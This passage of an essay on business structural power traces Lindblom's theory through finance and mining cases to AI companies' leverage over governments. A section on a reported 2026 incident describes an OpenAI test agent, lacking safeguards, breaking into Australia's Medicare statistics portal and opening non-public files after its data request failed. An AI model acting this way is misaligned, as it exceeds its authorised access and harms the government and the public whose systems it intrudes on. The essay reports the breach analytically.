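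Woll argues that finance is strongest when it collectively does nothing. This view is closer to Lindblom's than Culpepper and Reinke's is, because a government can fear the collapse of its banks without hearing from bankers.

### Mutual dependence

Drawing on the rescues, Pepper Culpepper argues in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (2015) that earlier scholars had studied only the state's need for capital, which made it hard to explain why business so often lost. He describes structural power as mutual dependence, in which the state and the firm need each other and either can threaten the other. A bank may be too big for the government to let fail, but it also needs the government's permission to operate. In *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (2016), Culpepper adds that structural power need not work automatically and doesn't guarantee any particular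 result.

HSBC's later trouble in the United States shows both sides of this relation. In 2012 American prosecutors had evidence that the bank had failed to stop Mexican drug traffickers from laundering money. If convicted, it could have lost its licence to operate in the country. But British officials warned that a prosecution might cause a wider financial crisis, and the Justice Department, fearing one, settled for $1.9 billion without a trial. HSBC agreed to pay because it needed the American market.

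Marsh, Akram and Birkett (2016) point out in *The Structural Power of Business* that Lindblom thought governments also had things business needed, including legitimacy and control over policy, and that he once called himself a ".4 pluralist". He expected government and business to negotiate.

Mutual dependence explains a government's power over one firm better than its power over business as a whole. Paulson could threaten Wells Fargo because other banks would have taken its customers, but he could not have closed all nine banks. Governments can likewise play companies off against each other, as Culpepper says, but they still depend on companies' combined investment.

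### What officials believe

In May 2010 the Australian government announced a 40 per cent tax on mining profits above a normal return. The government would also have borne 40 per cent of the losses on failed projects, so the tax, like the one in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, should not have affected investment. The companies couldn't move Australia's iron ore, but they warned that they would develop mines in other countries instead.

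Kevin Rudd, the prime minister who proposed the tax, writes in *How Mitch Hooke Axed the Mining Tax and Climate Action* (2020) that mining companies spent A$22.2 million on advertising against it in six weeks. At the campaign's height, he says, their television advertisements ran about 33 times a day. He also says the campaign served the two largest companies, BHP and Rio Tinto, while many other miners supported his plan. Rudd has an obvious interest in blaming the miners, since his party removed him in June 2010, when he was already losing support for other reasons. His successor, Julia Gillard, negotiated a much weaker tax with the largest companies. It raised little money, and the next government repealed it.

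Bell and Hindmoor (2014), in *The Structural Power of Business and the Power of Ideas*, conclude from this episode that business power "is not an objective condition". They argue that it depends on whether politicians and voters believe that investment is essential and that firms will really withhold it.

Their later research on British banks describes officials who stopped believing such a threat. Banks had long said that if they had to raise more of their funds from shareholders, they would lend less. After the crisis, the Bank of England concluded that safer banks would probably lend more. A new committee at the Bank with the power to set stricter rules adopted this view, and the banks found it harder to frighten officials.

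In *The Political Power of Big Business* (2014), Marsh and Chris Lewis reply that Bell and Hindmoor give only a partial account of Lindblom. Lindblom had always said that business power rests partly on influencing citizens' opinions, which was the purpose of the mining companies' advertisements. The mining case therefore fits his wider theory, but it is poor evidence that punishment is automatic. The companies spent millions of dollars to make the danger seem real, and the government retreated before anyone could find out how much investment the tax would have deterred.

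### When voters are not watching

Culpepper had earlier explained business defeats by how closely voters follow an issue. For *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. This can lead to large job losses, but voters rarely notice the rules that permit or prevent it. In the chapter *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, Culpepper explains that political parties have little reason to learn about such a technical subject. Managers know it well and care about it intensely, so legislators tend to accept their advice. He considers this deference and lobbying capacity more important to managers than campaign donations.

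Culpepper calls this quiet politics. *Quiet politics* (2011), a discussion of his book, quotes his definition of an issue's salience as its importance to the average voter "relative to other political issues". In the book's final chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he summarises his finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

This is hard to reconcile with a purely automatic mechanism, because a factory employs the same number of people whether or not voters are watching. But an official may fear both lost jobs and angry voters. He has only the jobs to worry about while an issue is quiet, but once it becomes noisy he may accept some loss of investment to avoid a larger loss of votes. The Blavatnik School of Government's profile of Culpepper describes this as a counterbalance to the advantages of business, which implies that those advantages remain.

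The Australian mining tax is a problem for Culpepper's rule. Few issues drew more public attention in 2010, yet business won. Smith's finding that public attention hurts business when voters oppose it fits the case better, because the miners persuaded many voters that the tax threatened their own jobs and savings.

Firms can also influence how noisy an issue becomes. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a 2021 collection of research on Culpepper's idea, argues that an issue's salience is socially constructed, not fixed. A company may try to keep a dispute technical while its opponents look for a scandal. In an interview published by the European Center for Populism Studies, Culpepper compares scandals to earthquakes that release built-up pressure, and cites Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data as an example. If business can keep most issues quiet, its defeats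 on noisy ones are a poor guide to how often it gets its way.

### Kalaitzake's defence of automatic limits

Kalaitzake (2022), in *Structural Power without the Structure*, accepts much of the newer research but thinks it answers a different question from Lindblom's. A government chooses from a range of policies that it considers realistic. Culpepper and the others explain the choice, while Lindblom wanted to know why the range was so narrow. In Kalaitzake's terms, structural power sets the limits, and bargaining determines the selection within them.

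A government might consider taxing bank profits at 20, 25 or 30 per cent, for example, but never taking over the banks. If it chooses 30 per cent, the banks lose a dispute they cared about but remain privately owned. Lindblom called tax rates and the details of regulation "secondary issues", as opposed to the grand issues that governments and businessmen leave alone. He thought businessmen felt embattled because they were fighting "on the edge of a battlefield most of which they long ago captured".

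On this view, a business defeat over exhaust fumes doesn't refute Lindblom. Kalaitzake also quotes Vogel's 1983 admission that pluralists paid "insufficient attention" to the boundaries of corporate influence and to how political agendas form.

Kalaitzake replies to Bell and Hindmoor that officials' beliefs matter only in some circumstances. He distinguishes four situations by whether officials expect investors to leave and whether investors actually leave.

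| | Investors leave | Investors stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials expect them to leave and offer concessions** | Point of no return: Greece, 2009–12 | Self-inflicted wound: German, Dutch and American spending cuts, 2009–10 |
| **Officials do not expect it and offer nothing** | Automatic recoil: France, 1981 | Bluff call: British bank rules after the crisis |

Greece is his clearest case. After revealing that its budget deficit was twice as large as previously reported, the government promised spending cuts and accepted the terms of an international rescue. Over the next two years, lenders still demanded between 10 and 35 per cent interest on its ten-year bonds. They wanted Greece to cut spending, but they knew that the cuts would shrink the economy and make its debts harder to repay. The government therefore could not satisfy them, whatever it believed or conceded.

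Kalaitzake agrees, however, that belief or ideology explains why governments cut spending when investors were happy to lend cheaply. It is often hard to tell at the time whether investors are staying because officials made concessions or because they never meant to leave.

Kalaitzake also criticises researchers for explaining only why countries differ. After 2008, the terms of bank rescues varied, but nearly every government decided it had to rescue its banks, and usually protected their creditors from loss. Financial reforms were then delayed or weakened in one country after another. He thinks this common pattern needs explaining more than the differences do. Dependence on finance may explain it, but so may other things these countries had in common. Banks lobbied in all of them, their regulators negotiated common standards, and officials feared that if one large bank's creditors lost money,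 other banks' creditors would panic.

### What would count against the defence

If the limits in Kalaitzake's theory are wherever business stops losing, no business defeat could count against the theory. It can be tested only if its defenders say in advance which policies are outside the limits and what will happen to a government that tries one.

Lindblom's list of undisputed matters included private ownership of productive assets. In 1976 Sweden's main trade union confederation proposed that large companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year to funds controlled by employees. Within a few decades, the funds would have owned much of Swedish industry. The proposal became a central issue in Swedish politics, which counts against the claim that automatic limits keep such ideas off the agenda. But parliament weakened the plan so much in its 1983 law that the funds could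 never have taken control of the economy, and a later government abolished them.

Business fought the Swedish plan with years of advertising and a march of about 75,000 people through Stockholm. Share prices rose strongly in 1983, so the weakened law evidently didn't cause investors to panic. This looks more like a victory for instrumental power than an automatic limit, though officials may have weakened the plan partly to protect investment. Sweden also restricted the movement of money abroad at the time, so a better test would be a similar plan in a country that investors could easily leave. If that plan became law in full and private investment didn't fall, it would be strong evidence against Kalaitzake's theory.

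Kalaitzake also predicts that a government that goes too far will probably face capital flight and retreat quickly. Liz Truss's government retreated within weeks. But successive governments took Britain out of the European Union and its single market even though most large companies opposed leaving. The pound fell by about 8 per cent against the dollar the day after the 2016 referendum, and business investment barely grew over the next three years. A defender could answer that leaving never threatened private property and was therefore within the limits. In that case, the limits allow governments to impose very large costs on business, and dependence on investment constrains governments less than Lindblom's comparison with a prison suggests.

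## Economic growth: what governments stand to lose if AI investment falls

Four American companies now invest so much that their plans affect the growth of the whole economy. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. That was almost twice the $257.4 billion they spent in the same months of 2025, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Much of the money paid for data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for the full year at $720–740 billion.

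Lindblom's automatic punishment could come from thousands of firms each cutting back a little, but AI investment is much more concentrated. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) finds that the growth in public companies' capital and research spending came entirely from the largest firms that were positive about AI. One board of directors could therefore visibly affect the economy, as U.S. Steel's could in Gary. But a government can bargain with four companies more easily than with thousands.

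### Why estimates of AI's share of growth differ

Gizmodo reports three very different estimates of how much technology investment contributed to American economic growth in 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of growth in the first half of the year. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39 per cent of growth in the third quarter to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the year.

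The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to add up broader categories. One of these categories, information processing equipment, includes photocopiers and medical instruments, as Knightley points out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, written for the bank ING. A Richmond Fed article nevertheless attributed 92 per cent of growth to AI investment.

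Imports make a bigger difference. GDP measures what a country produces, but investment figures include equipment made abroad, so statisticians subtract imports to remove it. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre in Ohio, $70 million of it on servers from Taiwan. Statisticians record $100 million of investment and subtract $70 million of imports, which leaves the $30 million produced in the United States, mainly the building and its wiring. If the company cancels the project, the United States loses that $30 million of output and Taiwan loses most of the rest.

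In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) estimated AI's gross contribution to GDP by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers. They then subtracted net imports of computers and parts to get the net contribution. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters. The growth rate for late 2025 comes from Stocktwits' *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*.

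| Percentage points of annualised growth | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross contribution of AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Net contribution | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Growth of the whole economy | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Gross contribution as a share of growth | 150% | 56% |
| Net contribution as a share of growth | 28% | 35% |

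In late 2025, the gross contribution of AI investment exceeded the country's total growth. This is possible because other parts of GDP were shrinking and because the gross figure includes foreign output. When growth is close to zero, as it was then, a share of growth means little.

AI's net contribution to growth can vary widely between quarters. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that AI-related investment added about as much to that growth as AI-related imports subtracted, so their net effect was close to zero. Timing may partly explain this. If a company imports servers in September and installs them in November, the accounts subtract the import in one quarter and add the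 investment in the next. Until they are installed, the servers count as inventories, which grew quickly that summer.

Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier reduces this problem. Knightley does this and attributes 50 per cent of growth in the second quarter of 2026 to the broadest category of technology investment and 44 per cent to a narrower one. The share falls to 36 per cent after he subtracts imports. His final estimate is about a third, because some of the remaining computers and software have nothing to do with AI. That is probably the best single figure for 2026, though it still relies on categories much broader than AI.

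The net figure is also the better guide to what the United States would lose directly if investment fell, since most of the imports would stop too. But it measures the effect of increases in investment. If the four companies spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, their contribution to growth would fall to roughly zero, even with no data centres cancelled. A government that relies on the boom for growth therefore needs the companies to invest more every year.

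### How a fall would reach voters

Construction workers would feel a fall in AI investment first. According to Knightley, data centres and power generation were the only kinds of construction in which spending was growing in the summer of 2026. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that businesses in several parts of the country were struggling to hire builders, so some of the workers would find other jobs quickly.

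A fall in share prices would affect far more people. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the summer of 2026, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares rose by 130 per cent. Many Americans hold such shares through their retirement accounts, and people who feel richer spend more. Knightley estimates that gains in wealth from AI added about 0.44 percentage points to GDP, though he had to guess how much of each extra dollar people spend. The richest fifth of households own 72 per cent of the wealth, so most voters would lose little directly, but they could still lose their jobs if richer people spent less on things like eating out.

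Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, estimates that a $10 trillion fall in share values would reduce consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 per cent of GDP. He doubts that this would push a healthy economy into recession. In a second presentation, *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, he adds a loss of 0.35 per cent from lower investment. He calls the total of 1 per cent "halfway to recession" because he thinks the economy's sustainable growth rate is below 2 per cent a year.

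Borrowing could make a fall in AI investment worse. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' operations brought in $498 billion in cash, barely more than they invested. Together with the software company Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds over the same period, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, warn that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow as fast as their investment. Pension funds and insurers own many corporate bonds and would share the losses. Bivens did not think the AI boom's financing was as fragile as that of the housing boom before 2008, when a fall in house prices brought down banks.

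State governments can't borrow as freely as the federal government, so a fall in tax revenue soon forces them to cut services or raise taxes. California is especially exposed because it taxes the gains its richest residents make on shares. After the dot-com boom ended in 2000, its revenue from capital gains and stock options fell by about two-thirds. In 2003, with the state deep in deficit, voters removed Governor Gray Davis, whom many also blamed for power cuts. Davis had not caused the crash, but Lindblom's third premise requires only that voters hold officials responsible.

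### Whose investment would a rule deter?

The companies that develop the most capable models are not always the ones that build the data centres. Alphabet and Meta do both. Amazon and Microsoft mainly rent computing to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of them. A law could therefore cost Anthropic money without giving Amazon a reason to build fewer data centres.

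Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic reports another $17.0 billion in the third quarter, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. That was still only about a twelfth of what the four big companies invested.

Suppose a law required outside tests costing $50 million before the release of each new model. Anthropic could pay for the tests on dozens of models from one quarter's revenue. The tests might delay a model by three months, which could cost the company far more. But customers would keep using its older models in the meantime, and those need data centres too, so the law would probably have little effect on data centre construction.

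A limit on the computing power used to train a model, by contrast, would mean companies need fewer chips for training, and investors might doubt that future models would justify the data centres already planned. A ban on new data centres would reduce investment directly. Officials who say that "regulation" threatens growth may therefore be right about such a ban but not about the tests.

The law might still reach the cloud and chip companies through their shares in the labs. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. WLRN reports that it also planned to place $26 billion of shares privately with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. With the founders' shares, the public sale came to $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in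 history* (2026). A public listing also gives ordinary savers a stake in the company's success, which should make politicians more careful about harming it.

The direct effect on spending would be small, though. If Anthropic lost half its value, consumer spending would fall by about $15 billion, or 0.05 per cent of American GDP, according to Bivens's rule of thumb that people spend two cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose. The danger to growth would come from a loss of confidence in AI companies generally.

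### The backstop and the warning of recession

In November 2025 two statements from the White House showed the difference between depending on one company and depending on a whole industry. OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, while its revenue was running at around $20 billion a year. On 5 November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a public event that borrowing for chips would be cheaper with a government backstop, meaning a guarantee to repay lenders if the company could not. After an outcry, she and the chief executive, Sam Altman, both said that OpenAI was not seeking one.

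David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout the next day. He said the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. That would give the government the same advantage over any one company that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had over Wells Fargo in 2008.

Less than three weeks later, Sacks cited a newspaper report that AI investment accounted for nearly half of American growth in the first half of the year. He wrote that a reversal would risk recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Some readers thought he was preparing to argue for a bailout. He replied that he still opposed one and did not think the industry needed it, according to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025).

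The two positions are consistent, because a government can let one company fail and still fear a fall in investment across the industry. Ruling out a bailout is also easy while no company needs one. If OpenAI's failure threatened to bring down its suppliers and lenders, a later government might rescue it, as governments have rescued banks.

Sacks made the argument more strongly in May 2026, when he had left that post but was still on the president's science and technology council. "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is," he wrote, adding that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". Fortune (2026) reports his claim that AI had supplied 75 per cent of growth in the first quarter. That is more than twice the Federal Reserve economists' net estimate. If Bell and Hindmoor are right that structural power depends on officials' beliefs, the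 inflated figure may matter more than the accurate one.

Trump also used the boom to argue for policy. In November 2025 he said that AI investment had made the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that a patchwork of state rules could slow it, according to Mugglehead. When the first growth figures for the third quarter of 2026 came out, he told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well" (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Taking credit for growth makes it harder for a president to avoid blame when growth stops.

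These statements are weak evidence of deference, because both men favoured light regulation anyway. Tariffs are a better test, because Trump had made them central to his economic policy. AI-related products rose from 15 per cent of American imports in 2023 to 23 per cent in 2025. *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market* (Bove, 2026) reports that they added $200 billion to the trade deficit. Yet the administration largely exempted these products from its broad tariffs, according to Axios. Agreement with the companies can't easily explain why a government that wanted fewer imports spared the fastest-growing ones. Fear of losing investment could explain it, and so could lobbying by the companies that buy the chips.

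### Reasons to want less of it

Brandenburg wanted Tesla's factory partly for its jobs, but data centres offer far fewer permanent ones. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that a typical data centre employed about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and only about 50 once it was running. A governor therefore has less reason to please the owner once the data centre is built.

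A finished data centre can't be moved, and its owner has already spent the money to build it. Even after a new tax, the owner will keep it running as long as it earns more than it costs to operate. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, and the owner can put the next ones in another state. Local governments that tax the equipment, as Loudoun County in Virginia does, would then lose revenue even though the building stayed. Because this would take a few years, officials who raise taxes may not face the loss until after the next election.

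Voters want jobs, low prices and growth. Lindblom's argument is strongest when investment provides all three, which AI investment may not do. Prices of computers and related equipment, which had been falling for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, said in July that AI-driven demand was his main inflation concern and that monetary policy would have to respond if it kept inflation well above his forecast, according to MacroMicro. A central bank that raises interest rates for this reason deliberately slows investment, though its officials don't have to win elections.

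Employers also named AI as a reason for 112,713 announced job cuts, about a quarter of the total in the count Knightley cites. He adds that some employers may have named AI to impress investors. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres. Sacks answered that overregulation could make the United States lose the AI race, as Fortune reports.

How much a slowdown would hurt depends on why other investment has been so weak. Knightley finds that business investment outside technology was lower than a year earlier for six quarters in a row. If data centres have taken the builders, electricity and loans that other firms needed, a slowdown would let those firms invest more. The Minneapolis Fed notes that private investment has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018, as one would expect if AI had mostly displaced other projects. But if tariffs and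 uncertainty about policy discouraged the other firms, they would not invest more, and total investment would fall. Bivens raises both possibilities without choosing between them.

A government that expects a bubble to burst has a further reason to slow it early, since a longer boom leaves more debt behind. Doing so is politically difficult because nobody would see the crash that was prevented, and the slowdown would come before the next election, while the crash might have come after it.

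### South Korea

South Korea has no frontier AI company, but Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to Soto and colleagues. If Amazon and Microsoft built fewer data centres, South Korea would lose exports and its government might lose votes, though the country has little influence over AI investment.

This gives the government unusual freedom to regulate AI models. A South Korean safety rule would hardly change how much memory American data centres buy, so it puts little of the country's AI-related income at risk. In January 2026, South Korea brought into force a broad AI law that covers both foreign and domestic developers. That fits the theory, but the government also hopes to attract data centres and build up domestic AI companies, and it promised firms at least a year without fines.

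## National strategy: states that rely on private labs

A government that did not care about growth might still hesitate to upset an AI company. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies may need the company's models. It may also rely on the company to keep the country ahead of a rival, and may be unable to find out what the models can do without the company's help. Lindblom built his argument on jobs, prices and growth, and gave much less attention to needs like these.

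### Capability

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to Gautam Mukunda's column in The Star, *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, OpenAI joined the arms maker Anduril in developing defences against drones, and American forces reportedly used Anthropic's models when they captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

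Governments have long bought weapons from private firms, but they usually specified the weapon and paid for much of its development. The AI companies developed their models mostly with private money and for civilian customers. They hardly need the Pentagon's money either. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in about $185 million a day, so the full value of a Pentagon contract was little more than a day's revenue. An AI company can therefore refuse close supervision and lose little revenue, unlike many of the defence contractors McNaugher studied.

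However, the Pentagon can replace a company that refuses, and signing with four companies made this easier. It has already replaced Google on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, recalls that Google's employees pressed the company to leave the project in 2018. Google let its contract lapse, and other contractors carried on with the work.

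Governments can also overestimate what they need. In 2026 the Australian government advised agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to protect themselves from hackers, and recommended that they first repair long-neglected basic security, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The advice covered only cyber defence, and an intelligence agency with millions of intercepted messages to read may well need such models.

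### A lead over rivals

An official who wants to stay ahead of China needs the whole American AI industry to keep moving quickly, whichever company leads. In January 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to revoke AI policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation". In February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In July the White House titled its AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*.

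Trump favoured light regulation anyway, but the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, finds similar language about a race with China under Joe Biden, who had regulated AI more. In October 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that American investment in AI had to go ahead at full speed to strengthen the country's position against China.

Foreign leaders courted the companies too. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the 2026 G7 summit in France. Mukunda writes in his column that the heads of seven governments treated them like peers. He thinks leaders invited them because they were too important to leave out. He adds that power is zero-sum, so if executives sit as equals at a G7 meeting, the people who represent everyone else have less power.

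The invitation suggests that the leaders wanted something from the executives. But G7 hosts regularly invite outsiders, and a seat at a summit is not a concession. A government dropping a policy to please the executives would be much better evidence of privilege. Leaders also do not necessarily lose power by listening to executives, and may learn enough to regulate their companies better.

### Knowledge

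Ministers who want to regulate a model need to know what it can do, and its developer nearly always knows first. After a summit on AI safety in 2023, Britain and the United States set up institutes to test the most capable models. Neither institute had the legal power to demand a model before its release, so both had to ask developers for access. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The AI Now Institute objects that companies such as Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, also helped set the standards for the tests.

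In 2026 the Trump administration, worried about cyberattacks, arranged for officials to examine frontier models before release. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that these examinations were voluntary and that the government kept its benchmarks secret.

Voluntary access gives testers a reason to be cautious about criticizing a company. Even without a threat, an institute may worry that publishing an embarrassing result will make the company slower to share its next model. Such caution would be hard to detect, because testers who softened a finding would be unlikely to say so.

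Governments could rely on the companies less if they had more experts of their own. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* traces the shortage to the 1980s and 1990s, when many governments handed their digital systems to contractors and lost the staff who understood those systems, which made them more dependent on the contractors. Universities can't easily fill the gap, since they released only 15 major machine-learning models in 2023, compared with 51 from companies.

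### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test in which an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, had to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get unpublished data from a government health institute, it broke into a portal that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament, dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June, Canberra time.

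Nobody in the government noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 1 September Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but did not report it, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). On 10 September OpenAI emailed a mailbox for security tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff found the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

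The government learned of a break-in at its own portal 83 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the break-in for about 54 of those days, then knew about it for the other 29 without telling the government. OpenAI said it had spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A legal duty to report would have shortened only this second period, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Better monitoring of the portal could have shortened the whole delay.

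The email also contained most of what the government first knew about the damage. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Services Australia could confirm the weakness in its portal on its own, but only OpenAI had the agent's records and knew what task it had given the agent. Government staff worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready to.

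Australia's response showed little deference to AI companies. In October a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. The committee also wanted to let companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies could see them early, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a duty to report incidents quickly and a regulator with the power to fine frontier companies, Boston 25 News reports in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

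The reporting duty was easy for the government to pursue. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies could previously decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, but that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome a duty to do so. The government's plan for independent evaluations, and its interest in making it a crime to fail to prevent a model from breaking the law, will be harder to pursue. It planned to introduce the legislation in 2027, which gives the companies time to object.

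The government was milder about the breach itself. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government could have done so, but Albanese considered the breach minor and it was unclear whether the agent had broken any Australian law, so not reporting it may have been ordinary judgement. Marles, who was also defence minister, said that Australia had to engage with the frontier companies if it wanted to shape AI.

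Like South Korea, Australia has no frontier company of its own, so a strict rule doesn't put a national lead at risk. The breach suggests that when a government depends on a company for information, it can become stricter once the public finds out about that dependence. Until then, the dependence protects the company, because ministers can't respond to an incident they haven't heard of.

### Is it the same privilege?

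One argument is that these needs give AI companies a stronger version of the privilege Lindblom described. Officials fear for the country's security, which they may value more than a few points of growth, and only a handful of companies can build the most capable models. Reis, drawing on theories of international political economy, argues that states have an incentive to remove barriers for companies that add to national power.

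How many alternatives a government has depends on what it needs. It can buy similar models from several companies. If it wants a national lead in AI, it needs the industry to keep advancing, much as it needs firms in general to keep investing, but it can let one company fail. It can't get information about one company's unreleased models from another. Google can't tell Australia what an unreleased OpenAI model did in June, so competition between the labs doesn't weaken a company's control over information about itself.

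Lindblom's mechanism also works less well here. A pollution rule gives a mill's owner a reason to invest less, but a lab that had to report incidents would still have no reason to stop selling models to the army. If a stricter rule did slow American research, voters would have no monthly figure for the country's lead over China like the one for unemployment. Officials would have to rely on estimates, often from people who work for the labs, so Bell and Hindmoor's point about officials' beliefs is especially important for national strategy.

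The opposite argument is that a state will eventually want to command a company it can't do without. Mukunda compares the AI companies to the East India Company, which ruled much of India and had an army of some 260,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's own. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held the company's shares or took its pay. Parliament put the company under a government board in 1784, but the British state took over its lands and army only after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

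Modern governments have moved faster. The United States took over its railways in December 1917, eight months after entering the First World War, and returned them in 1920. In August 2025 it took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for subsidies it had already promised. Chesterman also stresses that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and firms, even though a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it.

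### The Defense Production Act

The main American law for directing industry short of a takeover is the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and has to renew most of it periodically. It lets the president do several things:

- require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders, with a fine or up to a year in prison for wilful refusal
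- offer loans, guarantees and promises to buy, so that firms expand production
- require companies to answer questions and open their records

The government uses the first power routinely. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year, and Trump used the Act in 2020 to have General Motors build ventilators. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. President Truman didn't rely on the Act when he seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. A president who wanted to nationalise an AI lab would probably need a new law.

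Biden applied the power to collect information to AI in October 2023. His executive order required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic during a dispute over the limits the company sets on military use of its models.

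A priority order probably could not remove such limits. The regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could argue that it had never supplied a model without these limits. The government could answer that it wanted the same model on different terms. A simpler order, for more computing time or a place at the front of the queue, would be much easier to defend.

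The government cannot secure a lead over China by ordering labs to achieve one. General Motors could build ventilators to an existing design, but nobody can set a useful deadline for a discovery. The government would also depend on researchers, who can resign. Reis notes that their scarce skills and ability to move easily have given their protests some force. If many of them left a lab after the state took it over, the state would own the computers and an ageing set of models. To get faster research, it would have to offer money, land or electricity, the kind of inducements Lindblom described. The Act's own loans and promises to buy are also inducements.

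Governments can command companies most effectively when they want information. A company already has its test results and incident reports, and sending them to the government takes little time away from research. The United States once required reports on the largest models but dropped the requirement, so its lack of information isn't due to a lack of power.

### Does rivalry with China force deference?

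Many American officials and executives argue that strict rules would let China take the lead in AI. For a given rule, this argument holds only if the lead matters for security, the rule would slow American companies enough to lose it, and China would not slow down as well. A limit on the computing power used for training might slow American companies that much, but a duty to report break-ins would not.

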